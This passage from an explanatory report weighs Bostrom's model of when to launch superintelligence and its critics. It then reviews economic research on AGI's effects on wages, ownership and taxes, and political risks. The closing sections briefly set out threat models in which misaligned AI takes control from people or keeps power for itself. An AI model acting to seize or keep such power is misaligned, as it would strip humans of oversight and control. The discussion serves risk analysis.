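The next table gives rough calculations of how much this matters. They use Bostrom's formula but are not in his paper. In every row, the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1.

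| Assumption | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years of life without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 19% | 9 years |
| Tool AI raises the 40 years to 60 | 14% | 13 years |
| Superintelligence gives only 60 years, not 1,400 | 7% | 20 years |
| People go on dying at today's actual rate | 6% | 21 years |

The last row needs explaining. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Bostrom's model gets the average remaining lifespan roughly right but keeps the death rate constant, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. Their death rate will rise as they age, so the best wait in this case is between nine and 21 years. On Bostrom's own terms, the simple model overstates the urgency.

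At the actual death rate, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, then as a rule of thumb the delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If that risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by two points, which is easily enough. Starting from 5%, the same rate of decline cuts it by half a point, which is too little to justify the wait.

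Bostrom accepts that better medicine would change his answer. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be very low. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because trials and distribution take time. Trials and distribution would also delay a superintelligence's treatments, though.

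One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom tests many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely a breakthrough on ageing is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow and that AI might speed it up, but he gave no probability. This is a serious gap because his conclusion depends heavily on that probability.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

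Bostrom then changes the basic model in several ways. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, most of these changes shift the best waiting time by only a few years.

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year makes the centuries after launch count for much less, and lengthens the recommended wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

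Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If life after launch were twice as good, the wait would fall to 6.7 years at the same discount rate. Even a far better life would not always justify launching immediately, because people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Extra years also have diminishing value. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total years (discounted and adjusted for quality) to the power of 0.74, based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by only 1.67, so a fair coin toss is a bad bet. The wait goes back up to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

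A more elaborate version assumes that researchers will learn about safety fastest once they have the finished system. Under that assumption, the best policy is often to build AGI as quickly as possible and then pause before releasing it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. The best course in that case is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

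The length of that pause is less precise than it looks, because it depends on when Bostrom assumes safety progress will slow. He assumes that safety improves very fast for 0.3 years after AGI arrives, fairly fast for one more year, and slowly after that. In his model, the best time to end the pause is usually when fast progress ends, so many of the best pauses are exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years long. If fast progress lasted five years, the best pause would probably be much longer.

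Bostrom also adds safety tests, which let people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though by less than 4%, because the tests he imagines are crude. They can detect a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Tests are also useless if a company intends to launch regardless of the results.

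### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after launch, so she loses no life expectancy by waiting another year. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 6% chance of dying within a year. With the 50% starting risk and a k of 0.1, the formula suggests that the 80-year-old should want a launch within about three years, while the 20-year-old should be willing to wait for decades.

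Some ethical theories give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. But this conclusion depends on what counts as being worse off. Someone might think that dying at 30 is a tragedy and that living much beyond 70 adds little. On that view the young have the strongest claim, and the best launch date is much later.

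Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more time.

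### How a pause could backfire

Even where his models favour a delay, Bostrom warns that governments could carry it out badly. If they pause too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, AI could advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt.

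He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Decisions about AI will probably rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who therefore gain from waiting. When the pause is due to end, a new group of healthy leaders may have the same reason to extend it.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leader is only a few months ahead, far less than the nine years in the example. A longer wait would need governments, and probably an international agreement, with all the dangers he lists.

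A LessWrong reader replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, which is no argument against a pause that works. This is fair, but anyone proposing a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom's list would be more useful if he had estimated how likely these failures are and compared them with the risks of rushing. He does say that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

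### Children and future generations

Most of the criticism concerns what Bostrom leaves out. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people value things that a count of healthy years can't capture, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. A parent might refuse a gamble that raised her own life expectancy if it also put her children at risk.

Bostrom discusses part of this in the paper. He writes that old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. This argument works for concerns about when relatives die, but less well for extinction, because someone who wants her family or country to continue after her death loses that completely if everyone dies, and gains nothing comparable from an early launch.

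Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of living forever. If they had, there might be nobody alive today.

One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people's life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the model's formula, the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. A small amount of concern for future people is enough to overturn the advice to hurry, at least in this case.

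How much people care about future generations is disputed. Bostrom points out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on preventing harm to later ones. Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly, but many more did when asked to imagine that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future. People may not have thought much about the long-term future.

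Bostrom himself gave the best-known argument for the other side in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, and that every year of delay loses some of them. But because the universe will last for billions of years, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction loses them all. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who counts all possible future people equally should therefore care far more about safety than about speed.

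The two papers are consistent because Bostrom counts different people in each. In 2003 he noted that a person-affecting view would lead to a different conclusion. He told LessWrong readers that he would not endorse that view on its own, and sees it as one part of a more complete ethics. He had planned to analyse the timing from the other point of view as well, but left this out of the 2026 paper because it was already so long. The paper therefore answers a narrower question than its title suggests.

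### Who gets to decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. But he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He suspects that most people would think the question was mad if someone offered them a thousand years of life at a 20%, or even a 1%, risk of extinction.

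Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgeon can explain the odds without making the patient's decision. Bostrom's calculations could likewise inform the choice, whoever makes it. He expects that the people who do make it will not have the best moral claim to do so.

This answers the charge that he wants to overrule people, but the surgery comparison is still weak because a heart patient who accepts the operation risks only his own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of those who refused. Even a majority vote would let some people risk the lives of others. But waiting also harms people who may not have agreed to it, above all those who are already dying.

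Häggström also worries that impatient executives and politicians will treat Bostrom's conclusion as permission to go faster, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one ethical view implies. This worry has some basis. When a reader wrote that the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable", Bostrom replied that this was highly misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. But the table in his paper that contains this figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

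### Risking lives for money

So far this section has considered longer life as the gain from superintelligence. The loss from waiting looks quite different if the gain is mainly wealth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports an example in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. After 40 years, incomes are about 50 times as high, but there is about a one in three chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) that catastrophe has struck. Jones finds that, under some assumptions, people should accept that gamble.

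The crucial assumption is how quickly extra money loses its value. A simplified, one-off version of the choice shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth six units of wellbeing, and compare two kinds of people:

- For the first kind, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so wellbeing is 6 + ln(c), where c is income as a multiple of today's. A 50-fold rise takes it from 6 to 9.9, and they should accept a risk of death of up to 39%.
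- For the second kind, money loses its value faster, and wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. A 50-fold rise takes it from 6 to 6.98, and they should accept no more than 14%.

For the second kind of person, wellbeing can never exceed 7, so they would not accept a one-in-three risk even for infinite wealth. Economists often use formulas like this one, and it seems closer to how comfortable people behave, because they have a lot to lose and more money can improve their lives only so much.

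In most models, extra years of life keep their value better than extra income does. Bostrom notes that the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. The case for hurrying therefore rests mainly on medicine. If superintelligence made people rich but could not extend their lives by much, those who are already comfortable would have little reason to risk extinction for it. People in extreme poverty might reasonably decide differently, because more money would improve and lengthen their lives.

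In the basic version of Jones's model, a pause cannot make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that possibility in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported that some delay was best in certain cases.

### Keeping the option open

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre sees "an enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because humanity can still build superintelligence later if it waits, but cannot try again if it launches and fails.

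Bostrom's numbers support part of this. At today's death rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait, but more than nine-tenths of those now alive would still be alive at the end. If the launch kills everyone, nobody is left to benefit from a second attempt. But Aguirre wants to wait until superintelligence is guaranteed to be safe, and the best time to launch under the formula is well before that. Once the risk is very low, each further year of waiting saves few lives in expectation, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. On a person-affecting view, then, Aguirre is right to wait while the risk is high, but not to wait for a guarantee.

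The answer moves back towards his if we care about future generations. If their existence matters enough, lowering the risk from 5% to 1% could justify a delay of many years.

Waiting keeps the option of developing superintelligence open only if the world can still use that option later. In the meantime, another country might launch an unsafe system first, a permanent ban might end the option, or something other than AI could destroy civilisation.

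### Protection from other threats

Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, for example by countering engineered diseases and helping countries avoid war. He expects such dangers to grow as other powerful technologies appear. On LessWrong he added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people alive today even if humanity eventually recovered. If people were safe from these threats, he said, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

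Another rough calculation with the formula, again not Bostrom's own, suggests how much this matters. If something other than AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and superintelligence would remove this danger, m0 rises from 2.5% to 3.5% and the best wait falls from about nine years to seven. A danger of 0.1% a year would shorten the wait by only about four months. If we count only people now alive, ordinary deaths matter much more than other catastrophes unless the catastrophes are very likely.

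For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, other threats are the main reason not to wait indefinitely. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so they drop out of the calculation. If b is the yearly chance that something else ends it, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to:

p = b/(b + k)

If k is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%, a yearly danger of 1% means launching after 17 years, when the risk has fallen to about 9%. With a yearly danger of 0.1%, the wait is 39 years and the risk falls to about 1%. Most estimates of the danger from natural causes such as asteroids are far below 0.1% a year, so the argument depends on dangers that people create.

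Advanced AI is itself one source of those dangers. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI could help people make new biological weapons or start a major war, and argues that any pause should therefore be short once such systems exist. But these dangers are also a reason not to build the systems quickly, since the fast development he recommends before a pause would contribute to them.

Superintelligence is not obviously necessary for defence either. Researchers can already use AlphaFold to study the proteins of dangerous viruses, and governments could do far more to detect outbreaks early, stockpile protective equipment and keep vaccine factories ready. These measures would not stop every attack, and a superintelligence might invent much better ones. But any protection that tools and ordinary preparation provide would lower b and so, like better medicine, reduce what would be lost by waiting.

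## What would superintelligence do to work, wages and ownership?

Most people live mainly on wages, so a richer economy helps them only if their work keeps its value or they get income in some other way. Estimates of what people would lose by waiting for superintelligence often leave this out and treat the extra wealth as if everyone received an average share of it.

Economists have mostly studied this question for AGI, because an AI that matches people at every task is enough to change what determines wages. Superintelligence would probably bring the same change faster, for example by designing better robots and finding ways to do each task with less computing power.

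### Why machines have raised wages so far

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, while wages in industrial countries have risen enormously. When power looms took over weaving in Britain, the handloom weavers lost their trade. But cloth became cheaper, and people spent what they saved on other goods, which workers had to make. The looms also raised the value of tasks they couldn't do, because cloth factories still needed mechanics, clerks and salespeople. Later generations moved into jobs like these.

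*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how this process could break down. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Automation raises wages at first by making the economy more productive, but later lowers them because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain.

The turning point depends on how many machines there are. Suppose there are K machines and L workers, each able to do the same amount of work, and the economy needs equal amounts of every task. If machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, those tasks will occupy Φ(K + L) machines or workers. When there are fewer machines than that, some people have to do work that a machine could also do, and employers will pay them no more than a machine costs. Other workers' pay falls too, because these people would compete for any job that paid better. This happens when:

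Φ > K/(K + L)

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 machines per worker and 61% of tasks automated. Without further investment, wages would collapse once machines could do 82% of tasks. To prevent a collapse when machines can do 95% of tasks, companies would need at least 19 machines per worker. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If it doesn't, wages fall to a little over a third of their initial level under the paper's starting values.

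| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI arrives |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
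| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year even though wages have collapsed. Wages could also collapse without AGI if automation came fast enough, as in the last scenario, but they would recover once companies had built enough machines.

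### The cost of an AI as a ceiling on wages

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour, and an AI system can do an hour of her work with computing that costs $10. No employer has a reason to pay her more than $10. Today she could look for a job that AI can't do. With AGI, every job would have a ceiling of this kind:

highest wage = computing needed to do the work × price of computing

If an AI could do a nurse's work for $25 an hour, a worker who retrained as a nurse could not earn more than that. If the price of computing then halved, the most she could earn would also halve, both in nursing and in her old job.

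However, the price of computing depends on what else people could do with the computers. If the chips that could do the bookkeeper's job could instead earn $60 an hour designing drugs, it would make sense to leave the books to her. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes this point in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). In his model, people still earn something after AGI because hiring them frees computers for other work. But their wages eventually stop growing, while the economy keeps growing as companies add computers.

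If 100 workers and 100 computers each produce $20,000 a year, the workers receive half of all income. If companies then build another 9,800 computers that are equally productive, the workers earn the same as before but receive only 1% of the total. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero.

The rest would go to the owners of computers and of the resources they need, such as energy, land and minerals. Chip owners may not gain the most in the long run. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns while it is scarce, then ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it. Land would stay scarce because companies can't build more of it. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource that takes a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and 15 years later labour has lost its scarcity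 value.

### Carvalho's worst case

These models leave out politics. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho includes it in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which describes how human-level AI could put most of the world's economy in the hands of a few people.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments are desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect them from spies. With cheap money and light regulation, these companies buy up power stations, chip makers and firms that use AI. Other businesses dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, after which they can't easily go back. The AI companies then raise their prices and take most of those businesses' profits. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole".

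In the next stage, the owners stop needing other people at all. A family with a car factory could convert it to make robots that grow the family's food, build its houses and cook its meals. The family would live well while hiring nobody and selling almost nothing, so measured GDP could fall. At the extreme, the owners abandon the rest of the population or even let it die.

The first stage depends on the best AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho thought this became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. If rivals can catch up cheaply, AI developers cannot charge as much, though companies that build popular services on the models might still become very powerful. The evidence since then has been mixed. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, the better downloadable model solved little more than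 half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra.

The second stage could happen even if AI were cheap and widely available, because anyone with enough money could replace workers. But it would require very capable robots, and owners who feel little loyalty to their fellow citizens.

Carvalho calls his scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and does not estimate its probability. He also says AI might create great abundance and freedom. The full scenario seems unlikely, because many things would have to go wrong in turn, and governments and rival businesses would have strong reasons to resist the AI companies. The claim that owners would no longer need workers is much more plausible, because it follows from the wage ceiling if machines can also do physical work.

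### Institutions that depend on wages

Most OECD countries tax wages much more heavily than income from capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. A government that takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits collects 24% of national income if wages make up 60% of that income and profits make up the rest. If wages fall to 45% of national income, it collects about 22%, and if they fall to zero, 15%.

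That could still be more money than before if the economy had grown enough, but many more people would need support. Countries that buy their AI from abroad would have a harder time because most of the profits would go to foreign companies, which could shift them to tax havens.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore recommend moving the main burden of tax away from labour. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they suggest relying on consumption taxes at first. Later, autonomous AI systems might use a growing share of output, leaving too little human consumption to tax. Governments might then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax rate to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow.

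State pensions would suffer in a similar way, because they mostly pay today's pensioners out of taxes on today's workers. Carvalho cites an official estimate that US government promises exceed the money set aside for them by $79.5 trillion over 75 years, almost all of it for Social Security and Medicare. Lower wages would widen that gap, as would treatments that let people live to 150. Pension funds that own shares, by contrast, might do very well.

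Unions would lose most of their power. A strike works because it costs the employer money, and it would cost very little if copies of an AI could take over the same day. That loss of bargaining power could also weaken democracy.

Education might no longer lead to a good income. Carvalho cites AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind that went from matching the average contestant in coding competitions to beating 85% of them. A student who hears this has less reason to learn programming. If fewer people learn it well, the same AI might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. He fears that this cycle could cause human skills to collapse. This is speculative, and he notes that Go players have learned from AlphaGo's moves, though few people learn Go to earn a living.

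An economy can keep growing while producing very little for most of its population. Some people assume that companies will always need workers because workers are also customers, but in the long run the owners could spend the money themselves on data centres, spacecraft or larger estates. A sudden wave of job losses could still cause a slump. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wealth tax and a basic income would be needed partly to keep people buying what AI produces.

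Competition would also be harder to protect. Regulators usually ask whether a merger will raise prices, but Carvalho wants them to ask how much of the economy one person or company controls. Someone could buy 51% of a company, use it to buy 51% of ten others, and use those to buy many more. In his example, $90 billion is enough to control companies worth $300 billion.

### What has happened to jobs so far

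All the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns today's AI, which is still far from able to do every job. It can show whether AI has begun to replace workers and who is affected first, but not what superintelligence would do to wages.

The most discussed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of economy-wide job losses. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. One plausible reason is that AI is better at what graduates learn from books than at what people learn on the job.

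Researchers disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that put the gap at 16%, accept that young people in these fields are struggling but doubt that AI is responsible. Another possible cause is the sharp interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023, which made companies more cautious about hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, which is hard to blame on rate rises several years earlier.

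A study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a much smaller effect. *AI and jobs, again* reports that the study used five measures of workers' exposure to AI. Three showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Both studies could be right, because a company can stop hiring graduates while keeping its existing staff.

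Anthropic's head of economics, McCrory (2026), writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that one in five American companies now uses AI in at least one part of its business, but that AI does not yet systematically handle every task in any job. While that remains true, automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, just as looms made mechanics' work more valuable. The stable job market of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do the remaining tasks.

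### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues work out what different rates of AI progress could mean for the US economy by 2030. They distinguish cognitive workers, such as managers, programmers and office staff, from everyone else. The table combines their figures with some from The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (2026).

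| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI. Their total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Compared with no AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and about 34% higher in other occupations.

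The model predicts a large gain for electricians and builders because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work becomes scarcer and better paid. Superintelligence might overturn that assumption. If AI also designed cheap and capable robots, those wages would face a ceiling too. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed workers would spend less and cause a slump.

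These scenarios are not forecasts, and the team gives no probabilities for them. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical expectations were close to the substantial scenario.

Anthropic sells AI and might benefit from making its effects look large, but in the paper Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean either that AI will change little or that an extreme change has only just begun. Almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that they think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on.

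### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that machines could make human work worthless, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it frees her time for legal work. Similarly, people might do the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest.

This argument depends on the lawyer's time being scarce. If she could make a copy of herself for $2 an hour, she would have no reason to pay a secretary $20. Comparative advantage implies that people could still find some work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Farmers got rid of most of their horses once they had tractors, because a horse's work no longer paid for its feed.

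Computing may be scarce enough to protect wages for a while. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. On the middle estimate, matching eight billion brains would take about 20 years even if computing capacity doubled every year. But those estimates are a few years old, and an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

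Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would not become poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AI and go on producing and trading as they do now. If total wages in the wider economy fell below today's level, moving people into that zone would be profitable, so competition should keep total wages at least that high.

He concedes that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources. The zone would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. He expects this problem to be limited, because AGI would also help to produce more energy and make better use of land. Korinek and Suh are less optimistic, since in their model any fixed resource eventually lowers wages. They disagree about how far technology can relieve these shortages, and the answer matters most to people who own no land. Even if the argument holds for workers overall, a worker whose skills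 had been scarce could still lose most of her income.

### Services that people want from people

Some people might prefer a human priest, judge or musician even if a machine performed just as well, and copying an AI would not produce another human. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if there is enough of this work.

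Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where results matter most, but less so for weddings, live music or sport. People still pay to watch human sprinters, for example, even though cars are faster.

Workers' earnings would depend on the share of income that people spend on human work. Suppose that share is only 10%, but the economy has become ten times as large. Workers would then earn as much as today's entire GDP, compared with the 60% of it they earn now, so they could be richer with a much smaller share of income. But they would depend mainly on customers who own capital, and somebody with no talent for performing or caring for others might find nothing to sell. Nobody knows whether the share spent on human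 work would be closer to 10% or 1%.

### Falling prices

The wages in these economic models are already adjusted for prices, so when Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, they mean that workers can buy less. If AI made goods much cheaper, people could live well on low money wages, but the models' wages already take cheaper goods into account.

Prices would also fall unevenly. Suppose someone earns $100 a day and spends $30 on rent and $70 on other things. If AI cuts both her wage and the price of everything except rent by 90%, she earns $10 and her other purchases cost $7, but her rent is still $30. Cheap copies of AI would help lower the price of legal advice, entertainment and software, and cheap robots would do the same for manufactured goods. Land in popular cities would remain scarce, and data centres might push up the price of electricity.

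### Sharing the income or the ownership

Redistribution is the only one of these responses that becomes more affordable as AI gets cheaper, because total income grows while wages stagnate. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would offset cognitive workers' losses, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. That is nearly twice the share the United States spends on Social Security, and no country has ever compensated displaced workers on that scale. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has told policymakers to "get ready to spend", according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

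A basic income would give everyone a regular payment from the government whether or not they worked. It is simple, and recipients would not have to prove that AI took their job. But people with no other income would depend on politicians to keep paying it. Taxes on robots or computing could help fund it, though they would discourage companies from building the machines that make everyone richer.

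Alternatively, the public could own part of the capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Governments could also build investment funds, as Norway has done with its oil revenue, or get AI companies to promise in advance to share any exceptionally large profits.

In the extreme scenario, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion and 54.8% of it goes to capital. A public fund that owned a fifth of all American capital would then receive about $4.9 trillion a year, or roughly $18,000 for each adult, before setting anything aside to replace worn-out machines. But the government would first have to acquire that capital, which would cost more once investors expected AI to raise profits.

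Governments could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers large gains in an AGI scenario, but the economy would forgo a growing share of output. Slower automation would also give people more time to retrain and governments more time to change their taxes. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre fears that AGI would disrupt work far too quickly for society to adjust. He adds that retraining may not help if AI is also better at the new job.

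The main obstacle to redistribution would probably be political. Carvalho argues that rich people accepted public schools, pensions and welfare partly because they needed healthy, educated workers and feared unrest, and that they would have little reason to accept a basic income once AI did the work. Some owners would surely support a basic income anyway, out of generosity or because they disliked living among poor and angry people. But it would be safer to spread ownership while workers can still strike, before AI replaces most of them.

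## What would superintelligence do to governments, democracy and relations between states?

Workers who can strike have power over their government as well as their employer. A government needs people to pay taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices, so it can't easily ignore them. If superintelligence could do all of this instead, citizens would lose some of that power. People also worry about who would command the AI, and what rival countries would do to stop them.

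### Obedient and misaligned AI

The best-known fear about superintelligence is that a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would take control from people. Obedient AI, which does what the people in charge of it want, could still do great harm if those people wanted to oppress others, or if millions of reasonable requests added up to a result nobody wanted.

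In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre writes that nobody knows how to make very advanced AI reliably obedient, and that people could not really command a superintelligence. He compares people in that position to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand anything the company did. But he thinks a perfectly loyal AI would also cause enormous problems, because companies would use it to replace workers, and governments would use it for surveillance and war.

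The table shows how the main political dangers depend on whether AI obeys.

| Danger | If AI obeys whoever controls it | If AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Governments stop needing their citizens | Rulers have less reason to serve the public | Rulers may lose power as well |
| A small group seizes power | The group can rule without soldiers or officials who might refuse | The AI may keep the power for itself |
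| The state overpowers society, or society escapes the state | Whoever has the better AI gains | Neither side may be in control |
| Rival countries attack | They fear permanent domination | They fear a disaster that would reach them too |

None of the four requires misaligned AI, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove any of them. The seizure of power by a small group is the only one that requires obedient AI, because a group can't rule through a system that doesn't obey it.

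### When a government no longer needs its people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine wrote a 2025 series of essays, The Intelligence Curse, about what happens when powerful institutions can do without ordinary people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people make money for them or could threaten their power.
2. AI that can do all human work would make the money instead, and would help rulers to detect and suppress threats.
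3. States and companies that no longer need people will eventually stop looking after them.

They conclude that most people would lose their income, public services and political freedom unless somebody changed these incentives. For example, a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to fund schools, even if parents always preferred human teachers.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), without assuming that anyone decides to neglect the public. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces people in each, people lose influence, and each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For instance, a company that grew rich from AI might lobby for weaker rules while AI-written news builds public support for them. People could end up permanently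 powerless without any single step looking like a takeover.

The third premise is the weakest, because a government could keep serving people it did not need. Drago and Laine test the premise on countries that depend on oil or minerals, which often have worse governments than countries with more varied economies. Economists call this pattern the resource curse.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to build a welfare state.

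Rulers who don't need their people's work may therefore still look after them out of fear. But superintelligence might also remove the reason for that fear. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every plot, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat most uprisings.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, overstates the lesson from oil. It includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. Its practical advice does not depend on this mistake. It urges governments to pass a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

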